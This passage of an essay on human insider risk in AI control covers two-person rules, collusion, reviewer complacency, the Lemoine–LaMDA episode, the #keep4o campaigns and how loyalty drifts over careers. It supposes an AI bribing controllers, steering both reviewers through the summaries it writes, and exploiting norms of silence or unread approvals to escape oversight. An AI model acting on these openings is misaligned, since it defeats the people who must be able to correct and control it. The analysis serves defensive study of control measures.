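An employer can't solve this by removing everyone who sees a psychiatrist, because most people with a mental illness are no danger to anyone, and such a policy would lead staff to avoid treatment or hide it. Ivins's plans to kill people were the alarming part of his case, and the people who knew about them did not decide whether he could handle anthrax.

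### Doubts about his guilt

The case against Ivins never went to trial, because he killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the spores genetically to a flask he had created and kept. In the days before each mailing, he had also worked alone late at night in the laboratory that held the flask, and he could not explain why. But investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and the fibres on them matched nothing they collected in their searches.

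In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the scientific evidence and noted how hard it was to measure the strength of the genetic link between the letters and the flask. The blog emptywheel (2011) quotes the committee's finding that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder. If the spores descended from it, someone must have grown a new batch. This is compatible with the FBI's account but adds a step for which there is no direct evidence. The expert panel found the FBI's case persuasive, according to Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011), although the panel's chairman had advised the bureau during the investigation.

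The FBI had also been wrong before, and its mistake shows that warning signs can look just as convincing in an innocent person. For nearly five years its main suspect was Steven Hatfill, a former Army virologist who had boasted of his expertise in biological warfare and filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that works against anthrax. The government eventually cleared him and paid him $5.82 million.

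Bunn and Sagan write that Ivins "probably" carried out the anthrax letter attacks, and that seems about right. Even if he didn't, screening failed, because the Army let a man who had described plans to kill two women work with anthrax for nearly 27 years.

If Ivins was guilty, he may have wanted fairly little. He feared that the Army would end the vaccine research he had devoted his career to, and the attacks revived it. He was also lonely. On the day the first letters were probably mailed, he emailed a former colleague: "I wish I had someone here that I could really open up to." An AI that worked with someone like him could offer sympathy and help with the vaccine.

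Some experts oppose monitoring scientists as closely as nuclear staff. Culp (2013) reports that two panels on insider threats in pathogen research rejected the broad use of random drug tests, yearly psychological assessments and compulsory access to mental health records. The panels doubted that intrusive monitoring would make unclassified research safer. AI researchers might well raise the same objection, which is one reason to look for protections that work even when nobody knows who is dangerous.

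### The two-person rule

A rule against being alone does not require anyone to judge a colleague's character. If Ivins's laboratory had enforced one, he could not have spent those nights alone with the flask. After an insider wrecked the turbine of a nuclear reactor in 2014, Belgium adopted a rule, still in force, that nobody may be alone and unwatched in a reactor's key areas.

The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires two authorised people to be present, each of whom knows the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, both officers must turn their switches together, and a second crew in another centre normally has to do the same.

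Rules that require several people probably work best against people whose motives are hard to share. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, cites a study of 62 insider crimes outside the nuclear industry. Money motivated 68% of the insiders who acted alone and 92% of those who conspired with other insiders. Most of the lone insiders who weren't motivated by money were emotionally disturbed or angry with their employer. Two people can easily split money, but it is much harder to recruit a partner for a private obsession. A two-person rule may therefore protect a lab well from someone like Ivins, but less well from an AI that can pay both people.

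Insiders worked together in about 10% of the crimes in one database, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide. But Bunn told the Stanford panel about a study of heists from heavily guarded sites, which involved several insiders more often than one. Where security is tight, the thieves who succeed will mostly be the ones who found enough help, so the second finding doesn't show that conspirators are easy to find. Still, managers seem to underrate the danger. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

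Criminals can sometimes get past a two-person rule without finding a disloyal person. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, two managers had to act together to open the vault. In 2004, thieves dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. The bank might have been safer if nobody, including the managers, had known until the last minute which two people would open the vault. An AI company could assign its pairs this way, as long as the AI did not draw up the rota.

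### Crews and groups that fail together

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Some had shared the answers, often by text message, and others had known and kept quiet. The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the launch officers at the base. All of them had passed the reliability screening for nuclear duty. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated a perfect score as a condition of promotion, and many officers came to see sharing answers as normal.

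A shared norm like this defeats a two-person rule because the partner no longer disapproves. Norms also keep people from reporting what they see. The cheating came to light because investigators looking into illegal drugs found the answers on officers' phones. If each of the 90 had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been only 1%.

Almost all of these officers would presumably have refused to launch a missile without orders, since a norm that excuses cheating on a test would not extend to mass murder. But many of the favours an AI might ask for would look more like sharing test answers. A team that already thought one of its safety checks was pointless might all skip it and say nothing. By the formula in the second section, if a norm of silence cut the chance that people report an AI's approach from 5% to 0.1%, the AI's chance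 of succeeding before anyone reported it could rise from 2% to as much as 50%.

The Air Force responded mainly by changing the conditions that had encouraged cheating. It surveyed its missile staff and accepted 98% of the more than 300 resulting recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFGSC Rolls Out Missileer Cure*. It moved to evaluating crews every 15 to 18 months so they could concentrate on their daily work. This seems sensible, because adding a third officer to each crew would have achieved little if that officer also had the answers.

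Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, argues that moving authority from individuals to groups does not remove human failure. His first reason is that bad news gets lost on its way up a hierarchy. He quotes a safety expert at the Department of Energy who complained that the department rewarded people for helping to cover up deficiencies. Orders also get lost on the way down. Citing Robert Kennedy's memoir, Dumas writes that President Kennedy had ordered the removal of American missiles from Turkey three times before the Cuban missile crisis, and learned during the crisis that they were still there. Similarly, a lab's managers could believe a two-person rule was in force long after the night shift had dropped it.

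Dumas also describes "groupthink", in which members of a close group protect their agreement by shutting out criticism. He worries most about a deluded but charismatic commander who draws a whole crew into his delusion. A missile submarine would make this easier, because the crew spends months cut off from everyone else and the commander controls their sleep, food and information. Dumas admits that this is unlikely. His examples are weak evidence about sailors, because they are religious sects, such as the one at Jonestown, whose members had chosen to follow their leader.

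The mechanism may matter more for AI than for submarines. If an AI writes the summaries that all its controllers read, it can influence both members of a pair in the same direction, even if they have never met. Dumas suggests countering groupthink by giving one person the job of finding fault with every decision and by listening to informed people outside the group. Both remedies would help, and they would help more if the fault-finder and the outsiders had sources of information other than the AI.

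### Partners who rely on each other

Two people can also be less careful than one because each trusts the other to be careful. In the year before the Fort Hood shooting, Hasan exchanged messages with Anwar al-Awlaki, a leading al-Qaeda cleric. A counter-terrorism task force in San Diego intercepted some of them and passed the case to its counterpart in Washington. Each task force assumed that the other was watching for more. Sixteen more messages, including offers of help to al-Awlaki, sat unread in an FBI database. An FBI supervisor later said that he would have opened an investigation if he had seen them.

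Suppose that one reviewer working alone would spot 90% of dangerous changes to an AI system. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and spots only 60%, together they will miss 16%, which is more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss.

A patient insider can exploit a reviewer who sometimes approves work without reading it. If the reviewer does this one time in five, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the insider's next ten changes will be approved unread, and the insider can use that chance if they can tell when it happens. The records will still show two signatures for every change. An employer can reduce this risk by asking the reviewer to do something that requires reading the change, such as independently writing down what it does.

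### Guards who become the threat

Sagan's 2004 warning about extra guards rests partly on the risk that guards will rely on one another. He also warned that a new guard may be an insider, as happened in Indira Gandhi's murder. After death threats against her, officials brought in additional guards, and one of her two killers was among them. He and the other killer, a guard she favoured, then arranged to be on duty together.

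Guards also commit many ordinary thefts. In one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, they committed 41% of the thefts that involved an insider. Guards may have had more opportunities than other staff, so the figure doesn't show that they are less honest.

Whether an extra person helps depends on what that person can do. Adding a second officer makes a launch harder if both must agree to it, but easier if either can launch alone. Many real jobs combine the power to stop an act with the power to carry it out. A guard who watches the vault may also hold its keys, and an engineer whom an AI company appoints to check a colleague's work may need the same passwords. The checker protects the company more, and with less risk, if they can block changes but not make them. Indira Gandhi's guards might have failed to kill her if they had been unable to choose their own partners.

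### How much the lack of launches proves

Defenders of several-person rules can reply that there has been no known unauthorised launch of a nuclear weapon. The rules probably contributed to this record, but nuclear forces also screen their staff and use coded locks, so it is hard to tell how much each safeguard contributed.

Very few people have a reason to launch a nuclear weapon. A missile officer can't sell a launch, and the retaliation might kill the officer's own family. But a thief can hope to sell nuclear material, and people have stolen it repeatedly. Insiders committed or helped with every theft whose circumstances are known. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. A controller who thinks that an AI is harmless and will pay well is in a position more like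 the thief's than the missile officer's.

The record is also short. Even if the chance of an unauthorised launch had been 1% a year, there would have been a 55% chance of none in 60 years. With 95% confidence, a clean record of that length rules out only an annual chance above about 5%. The record also includes some close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an American airbase shot at an intruder, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm. At another base, faulty equipment turned this into the signal for nuclear war, and the base commander stopped nuclear-armed fighters as they rolled down the runway.

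Case studies have the opposite gap, because they consist almost entirely of failures. An officer who decides against a betrayal because his partner is in the room leaves no record, and neither does a controller who turns down a bribe and tells nobody. Schouten cites a study of 49 sabotage cases, which found that managers or co-workers had noticed worrying behavior beforehand in 97% of them. Like the figures on spies' debts, this figure needs to be compared with the rate among harmless colleagues. We also can't tell from such cases how often a two-person rule prevents a betrayal, because nobody counts the ones it prevents.

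A lab could fill part of this gap by slipping forbidden changes into the work that its pairs review and counting how many they approve. The test would measure how carefully people check each other, but not whether they would resist a bribe, and it would work only if the staff had no warning. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the company that supplied the guards earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Inspectors found in 2004 that managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said the guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded laser hits, so that nobody could score them as dead.

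## People who have acted on behalf of an AI system

No AI is known to have bribed one of its controllers, but some people have taken an AI system's side without being offered anything. The best known is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google.

In 2021 Google was checking whether its chatbot LaMDA was safe enough to use in products. Lemoine, an expert on bias in AI, told Futurism in 2023 that for one quarter his job included looking for prejudice in LaMDA's answers. He was never on the team that built it. He also asked it about religion out of personal interest, and one of its replies said that it had a soul. Other replies described loneliness, a feeling of being trapped and a fear of being turned off, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022).

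Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, became convinced that LaMDA was a person of some kind. *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the memo he wrote with an unnamed collaborator, was more cautious, saying that nobody could yet answer the question definitively but that people should take it seriously. Lemoine says a vice president laughed at him when he raised the matter with executives.

Lemoine also sought help outside Google, inviting a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and then chose to retain this one. He said the lawyer later backed off for fear of losing his licence. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Lemoine also spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as Google's unethical treatment of LaMDA.

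Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July. It called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, according to Israel Hayom's *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022). Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

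Lemoine may have broken his employer's rules, but he acted mostly in the open, and there is no report that he tried to copy LaMDA or sabotage Google's control of it. Concern for AI systems can also make a person more cautious about building them. In 2023 Lemoine still believed that some AI systems have feelings, and he told Futurism he was leaning towards putting human-like AI "on the shelf" for 30 years.

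### One tester among hundreds

Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. If there were 300 of them, 1 in 300 reacted as Lemoine did. At that rate, a group of 20 controllers would have a 6% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 1,000 would have a 96% chance.

One case is a poor basis for a rate, though. Even if the 300 testers were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54 (95% confidence interval). They weren't a random sample, because we are only looking at LaMDA because one of its testers reacted this way. Including chatbots whose testers all stayed unmoved would lower the rate. But Google may also have missed people, since it could count only those who spoke up. We don't know what Lemoine's collaborator believed, and colleagues who saw what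 happened to Lemoine had good reason to keep similar thoughts to themselves.

The first position is right about the typical tester, who seems to have been unmoved by LaMDA. But one person put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer, even though hundreds of colleagues didn't respond the same way.

Google would also have had trouble screening Lemoine out. It wanted someone who cared about unfair treatment, and that concern may have contributed to his worry about LaMDA. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who thought he was mistaken, expected more people to share his view. "If one person perceives consciousness today, then more will tomorrow," she wrote, according to Michigan Public. Her prediction seems plausible because newer systems are far more capable than LaMDA, although people may also get used to fluent machines.

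### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Many more people have objected to the loss of GPT-4o, which was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days that August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical things such as work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

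The campaign did not prevent the second removal. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to investors such as Microsoft, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026). The main petition had 21,900 signatures that month, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026).

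By October it had 23,930, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also describes a vigil on 28 February where about 30 people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters.

In July a coalition asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. Publication would affect human control more than any of the campaign's other demands, because a company can't withdraw a model once anyone can copy it. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. That is a reasonable argument for releasing an old model, but it would not apply to a superintelligent one.

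Most campaigners seem to have acted for themselves and other users more than for the AI. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
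| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public interest and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

Only about 6% of the classifiable posts made a claim about rights or welfare, a category that includes users' rights as well as those of AI. These shares are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts, and Wu has so far compared only its coding of the reasons with a human coder's, on 200 posts.

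The #keep4o movement's own statement, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), also concentrates on how OpenAI treated its customers, accusing it of broken promises and short notice. A newer petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposes the retirement of ChatGPT's older voice mode in December, citing users' work, education and accessibility needs. Asking a company to keep a product is lawful, and people who had built their work or daily routine around GPT-4o had good reason to ask.

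In 2025, people with no inside access persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after the company had withdrawn it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern when users oppose a model's retirement because they are attached to it. This could be a problem even if the model has no goals of its own, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o or LaMDA was seeking allies.

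Working at an AI company doesn't always make people attached to its models. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon". This is only one post, but it suggests that users' feelings about a model may be a poor guide to how its controllers feel.

### How many users are strongly attached

The best available figures on attachment come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Earlier that month, Altman said ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to groups of controllers.

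| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Chance of at least one among 20 | Chance of at least one among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 3% | 78% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 1.4% | 50% |

The two groups overlap, so we can't add them. The figures are also not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its methods wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 ordinary users for attachment, about two thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. But the methods also miss people, and more people must show these signs at some point in a year than in any one week.

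Users are not screened staff, so the last two columns are only illustrations. Controllers know more than users about how the systems work, and their colleagues may notice if they are unwell. But a controller may spend all day with an AI, and Lemoine reached his conclusion despite his technical knowledge.

Even users with strong feelings seldom act on them. If every account that posted under #keep4o and everyone who signed the main petition came from the 1.2 million attached users, only about 1 in 190 of those users posted and about 1 in 50 signed. Both acts are easy and legal, so the share who would do something forbidden is presumably much smaller. However, the users had no access to the model's weights, so we can't tell what the most committed would have done with that access. The people with possible signs of psychosis or mania may need help, and we have no reason from these figures to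 think they would harm anyone.

An AI company can reduce attachment by changing the AI as well as by choosing its staff. OpenAI defines the problem as attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and it trained its models to encourage contact with other people. It estimates that this reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by about 80%. That is encouraging, although the estimate covers the model's replies rather than how users felt afterwards. The remedy also depends on the company's ability to shape its AI's behavior, which is uncertain for a superintelligent system.

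### When conscience favours the AI

A limit on selfish wants does not protect against someone who helps an AI out of care or a sense of duty. The reviewer from the first section valued $5 million at 40 points and would lose 90 by betrayal. Suppose 60 of those 90 come from conscience and 30 from the risk to her career and freedom.

| How she sees helping the AI | Conscience | Other costs | Total cost | What it would take |
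|---|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 60 | 30 | 90 | No amount of money is enough |
| As neither right nor wrong | 0 | 30 | 30 | More than $3.75 million |
| As a duty | −60 | 30 | −30 | Nothing |

Her desire for money is the same in all three rows. If she comes to believe that the AI is suffering or that her employer is wronging it, the conscience that used to protect the group now makes her a risk to it. She would act without payment, as Kendall Myers did when he spied for Cuba. Doubting that the AI will keep its promises wouldn't stop her either, since she isn't asking for anything in return.

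A controller who believes that an AI's interests matter morally could be wrong, but she is not necessarily unreasonable. Nobody has settled whether AI systems can have such interests, and a controller who raises the question openly is not being disloyal. The danger comes from a controller who is sure enough of the answer to act secretly and alone.

Sympathy could also reduce reporting. A controller who pities the AI but won't break the rules might refuse its request without reporting it, to spare the AI from punishment. As the second section showed, a fall in reporting can make an AI much more likely to succeed.

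The GPT-4o campaigns also suggest that people can share this motive more easily than a private obsession like Bruce Ivins's, so a two-person rule would protect less well against it. But the campaigners could easily find each other among hundreds of millions of users. A lab of 1,000 people would have fewer of them, and fixed pairs would make it harder for them to work together.

People who are attached to one model will not necessarily feel the same about the next. Many #keep4o supporters disliked GPT-5, so a controller devoted to an old system might be especially suspicious of its replacement. The most dangerous time may therefore be just before a company retires a model, when an attached controller has the most to lose by waiting to act.

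A company could ease that pressure by promising to store retired models instead of deleting them. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) notes that Anthropic made such a commitment in 2025. A controller who knew the company would keep the model's weights would have less reason to copy them in secret. The promise would do less to reassure someone who thought the AI was suffering while it ran, or who wanted it to be free. The company could give such a person a way to raise the concern and get a serious answer, which Lemoine says he did not get from Google's executives.

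## How wants change during a long career

A company might judge someone reliable at 30 and still depend on them at 55. The more people change over those 25 years, the less useful the early judgement is. Psychologists have followed large groups of adults for decades to measure how much people change.

They mainly report two measures. Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score on a trait. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to the others, and 0 if the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

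### Personality and values over decades

Average personality changes slowly and in a mostly reassuring direction. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average conscientiousness rose by 0.48 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.22, while neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotions, fell by 0.40. In a typical year, the average for a trait moved by about 0.02 standard deviations. Even this may be too high, because Schimmack (2019) found no significant change over 12 years in one of the German surveys.

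If people's reluctance to betray grew similarly, long-serving controllers would be safer than new ones. On the bell curve from the second section, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would cut the susceptible share from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

But individuals can move a long way from the average. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves at about age 16 with how they described themselves 50 years later. Rank-order stability averaged only 0.31, even after correction for measurement error. Depending on the trait, 20–60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could easily explain, usually towards greater maturity.

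People change a lot in their late teens and twenties, and probably change less between 30 and 55. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis with data on the rank-order stability of 178,503 people, found that stability levels off in young adulthood and hardly increases after 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) instead found that stability follows an inverted U over the lifespan. The meta-analysis also found that maladaptive traits are less stable than adaptive ones, which is a problem for employers because maladaptive traits are the ones they most need to track.

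Values may matter more than personality here, and they seem fairly stable. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The average correlation between the first and last surveys was 0.44, and the desire for power was the least stable value, at 0.38. But the average correlation between the first two surveys, only a year apart, was just 0.53. People's values can't have changed that much in a year, so most of the apparent instability must be measurement error. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 to correct for this error gives a rough 12-year correlation of 0.83.

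*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* adds that people's most important values are much more stable than less important ones. A controller who puts integrity first is therefore more likely to keep valuing it than one who merely approves of it.

### What a perfect test at 30 would be worth at 55

Tail risk is more sensitive to change than these correlations suggest. Suppose that reluctance to betray follows a bell curve at both 30 and 55, that the lowest 1 in 1,000 people are susceptible at each age, and that a perfect test removes everyone who is susceptible at 30. The next table shows the results 25 years later for a group of 1,000 people who passed.

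| Correlation between reluctance at 30 and at 55 | Share of people susceptible at 55 whom the test would have caught | Risk of at least one susceptible person at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 43% |

Even if susceptibility at 30 and at 55 had a correlation of 0.8, about three quarters of the people who are susceptible at 55 would have passed a perfect test at 30. Far more people start out fairly close to the extreme than at it, so most of those who end up there have moved. Nobody has measured this correlation for susceptibility, and the figures for traits and values are only a rough substitute. Still, to protect a group for a whole career, an entry check would have to predict susceptibility decades later unusually well.

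### Whether people can predict their own change

Controllers who honestly tell an employer that they expect to remain loyal might be wrong. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 adults either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. They compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change in their personality, values and preferences (such as favourite foods) than the older group remembered.

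*"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) raises the objection that the comparison relied on people's memories instead of measured change. Quoidbach and his co-authors had tried to check this with a separate sample of 3,808 people who took a personality test twice, about nine years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, close to the 0.51 for remembered change and well below the 0.65 for predicted change. This gives their view some support, but the separate sample took a different test from the people in the original comparison.

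According to Berreby, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another problem. Someone can expect to change in general and still be right to predict that each particular preference will stay the same. If each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess for every one of them, although two will change on average. This is a good objection to the study of preferences, but it doesn't apply to a version in which Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and found the same gap.

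A better method is to follow the same people over time. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) did this in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, with 155 American students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Both groups changed more than they had predicted. In the first group, students whose personality scores got worse had predicted a rise of 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores fell by 12 on average. Some of the fall must be measurement error, since the test had only five questions. Even so, the result suggests that people are especially bad at foreseeing their own decline.

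The illusion may not extend to life satisfaction. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) surveyed 2,390 Americans three times, about nine years apart. When asked how satisfied they would be in ten years, 38% predicted the amount of change correctly, 26% predicted too much and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri count this as evidence against the illusion because most people did not predict too little, but underestimates were still more common than overestimates.

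### Whether new wants replace satisfied ones

Paying controllers well protects a company less if they get used to the money and start wanting more. The economist Richard Easterlin thought people generally behave this way. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, including a second car, a holiday home and travel, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they owned, and that their wants grew as much as their incomes did.

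Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the data using all 11,865 participants. They object that Easterlin's work relied on selected groups, such as people of a certain age in a particular year, and sometimes used education in place of income even though participants had reported their incomes. In the full data, people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

This is hard to interpret because someone who owns nine of the ten listed goods can want only one more, so rich people may look satisfied because they already own most of the list. Bain and Bongiorno also looked at broader questions, and found that only about half of people wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. This is better evidence that not everyone is insatiable. But the share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so what people want can also change from decade to decade.

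Bain says that editors and reviewers resisted publishing the reanalysis. They told him that overturning a founding principle of economics required very strong evidence, but gave him no evidence for the principle when he asked. Reviewers also treated the ten-item list as a fatal flaw, although Easterlin had published using the same list. One journal editor wrote that the number of economists who believe in literal non-satiation is "very, very small". We have only Bain's account of this, and the list is a weakness in both analyses. Still, the editor in effect conceded that textbooks overstate the principle.

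Neither side has settled how one person's wants change as they become rich. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren Desirability of Growth* (2019) cites a 2005 survey by PNC Advisors in which people with at least $5 million felt they needed a median of $10.4 million, and those with at least $10 million felt they needed $18.1 million. People may want more as they get richer, but the survey compared different people, and those who always wanted the most may have worked hardest to get rich. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) found no income above which well-being stops rising. That would be hard to explain if people got completely used to money, unless they enjoy being richer than others.

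Someone who gets used to a higher standard of living becomes easier to bribe only if money comes to matter more to them compared with what they would lose by betrayal. The reviewer in the first section wanted $5 million, which was worth 40 points to her, and would lose 90 points by betrayal. If she later needs $10 million to be satisfied, but being satisfied is still worth 40 points, she will refuse every offer, as before.

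### Whether power changes people

Some controllers will gain authority during their careers, and many people believe that power corrupts. The most famous experiments are weak evidence for this. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students who played guards soon mistreated the students who played prisoners, but recordings show that a member of the research team had urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. In a similar British study 30 years later, the guards were reluctant to use their authority.

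Some findings on "power posing" have also failed to replicate. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that holding a dominant posture for two minutes changed their hormone levels and made them take more risks. A replication with 200 people found neither effect, although the participants said they felt more powerful.

Field evidence usually can't separate a change in character from a change in opportunity. Economists who compared winners and runners-up in Indian elections found that the winners' wealth grew 3–5% a year faster. Holding office seems to have made the winners richer, but the runners-up might have behaved the same way if they had won. It also matters who seeks power. As the section on careers showed, students who went on to work in finance were already less trustworthy beforehand.

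Promotion gives people more to sell, which is reason enough to recheck them even if power doesn't change them.

### Slow drift and sudden need

Research has found few reliable effects of illness, debt, divorce or bereavement on personality. In *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, Oeltjen and Kandler (2026) surveyed 623 people three times over four years, along with up to three people who knew each of them. The effects of an event varied with the person's age and gender, how they saw the event, how long ago it had happened and who was rating their personality. Oeltjen and Kandler also compared four reviews of earlier research and found no effect that appeared in all four. The most recent review covered 196,256 people and found only small effects.

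A crisis can make someone susceptible without changing their personality, by making an offer worth more to them. An operator who owes $200,000 may have the same character he had before he borrowed it, but he now has more use for a bribe. Illness in the family can have the same effect. A blocked career instead mainly reduces what a person would lose by betrayal. The death of the person whose good opinion mattered most could do the same.

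Gradual change can be as dangerous as a crisis. In the next table, the reviewer never wants more than $5 million, and the full sum is always worth 40 points to her. But she slowly loses faith in her employer, and as retirement approaches she has less of a career to lose.

| Age | Conscience and loyalty | Career and freedom | Total cost of betrayal | Smallest offer she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
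| 30 | 60 | 30 | 90 | None |
| 40 | 48 | 26 | 74 | None |
| 50 | 34 | 20 | 54 | None |
| 55 | 22 | 10 | 32 | Just over $4 million |

For at least 20 years she would refuse any amount of money, so even if a company could test her with real offers, it would see no change. By 55 she would accept some amount, although her wants are exactly what they were at 30.

Drift also leaves people more vulnerable to a crisis. Suppose her husband falls ill and the AI offers a treatment worth 45 points to her. The treatment and $5 million together are worth 85 points. She would have refused that offer at 30 but would accept it at 40, and at 55 the treatment alone would be enough.

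Drift could equally make her safer. Over 25 years, she might become proud of her record and close to colleagues she would hate to betray. Her wants might also shrink. In the lottery study, younger people were more likely to choose $100 billion, although a survey taken at one time can't show whether people outgrow such wants or the generations differ. Over the 12 years of Leijen and colleagues' study, the youngest generation came to care less about power, which is some evidence that people do change. But a long career doesn't guarantee safety, since about half of recent American spies were 40 or over when they began spying.

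### Rechecks, fixed terms and rotation

Yearly checks are better at detecting changes in someone's circumstances than in their character. Molouki and colleagues used a ten-question personality test on which scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.92. On such a test, a change must exceed about 0.8 standard deviations before an employer can be reasonably sure that it isn't measurement error. If a controller's conscientiousness fell by 0.05 standard deviations a year, an employer who compared each score with the previous year's would almost never detect the decline, while one who compared it with the score at hiring would detect it after about 15 years. Employers who use such tests should therefore keep the first result, although personality is a weak guide to susceptibility in any case.

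Colleagues may notice changes that a test misses, because someone who has worked beside the reviewer for ten years knows how she used to talk about the company. Other people should also be asked about a controller because those who change for the worse seem not to expect it, and self-reports don't always match what others see.

A sudden need calls for a faster response. A company that checks on controllers once a year would learn of a new debt after six months on average, but an AI that talks to the controller every day could learn of it that evening. The company can help sooner if controllers report a crisis themselves, and they are more likely to do so if they don't lose pay for it.

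Fixed terms limit how far a person can drift in a sensitive post and how well one AI can get to know them. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether they reduce betrayal, and one weakness is that a controller has less to lose from dismissal as the term nears its end. A company could offset this with a pension that controllers forfeit if they betray the company. If the pension were worth 20 points to the reviewer at 55, the total weighing against betrayal would rise from 32 to 52, and she would again refuse any amount of money.

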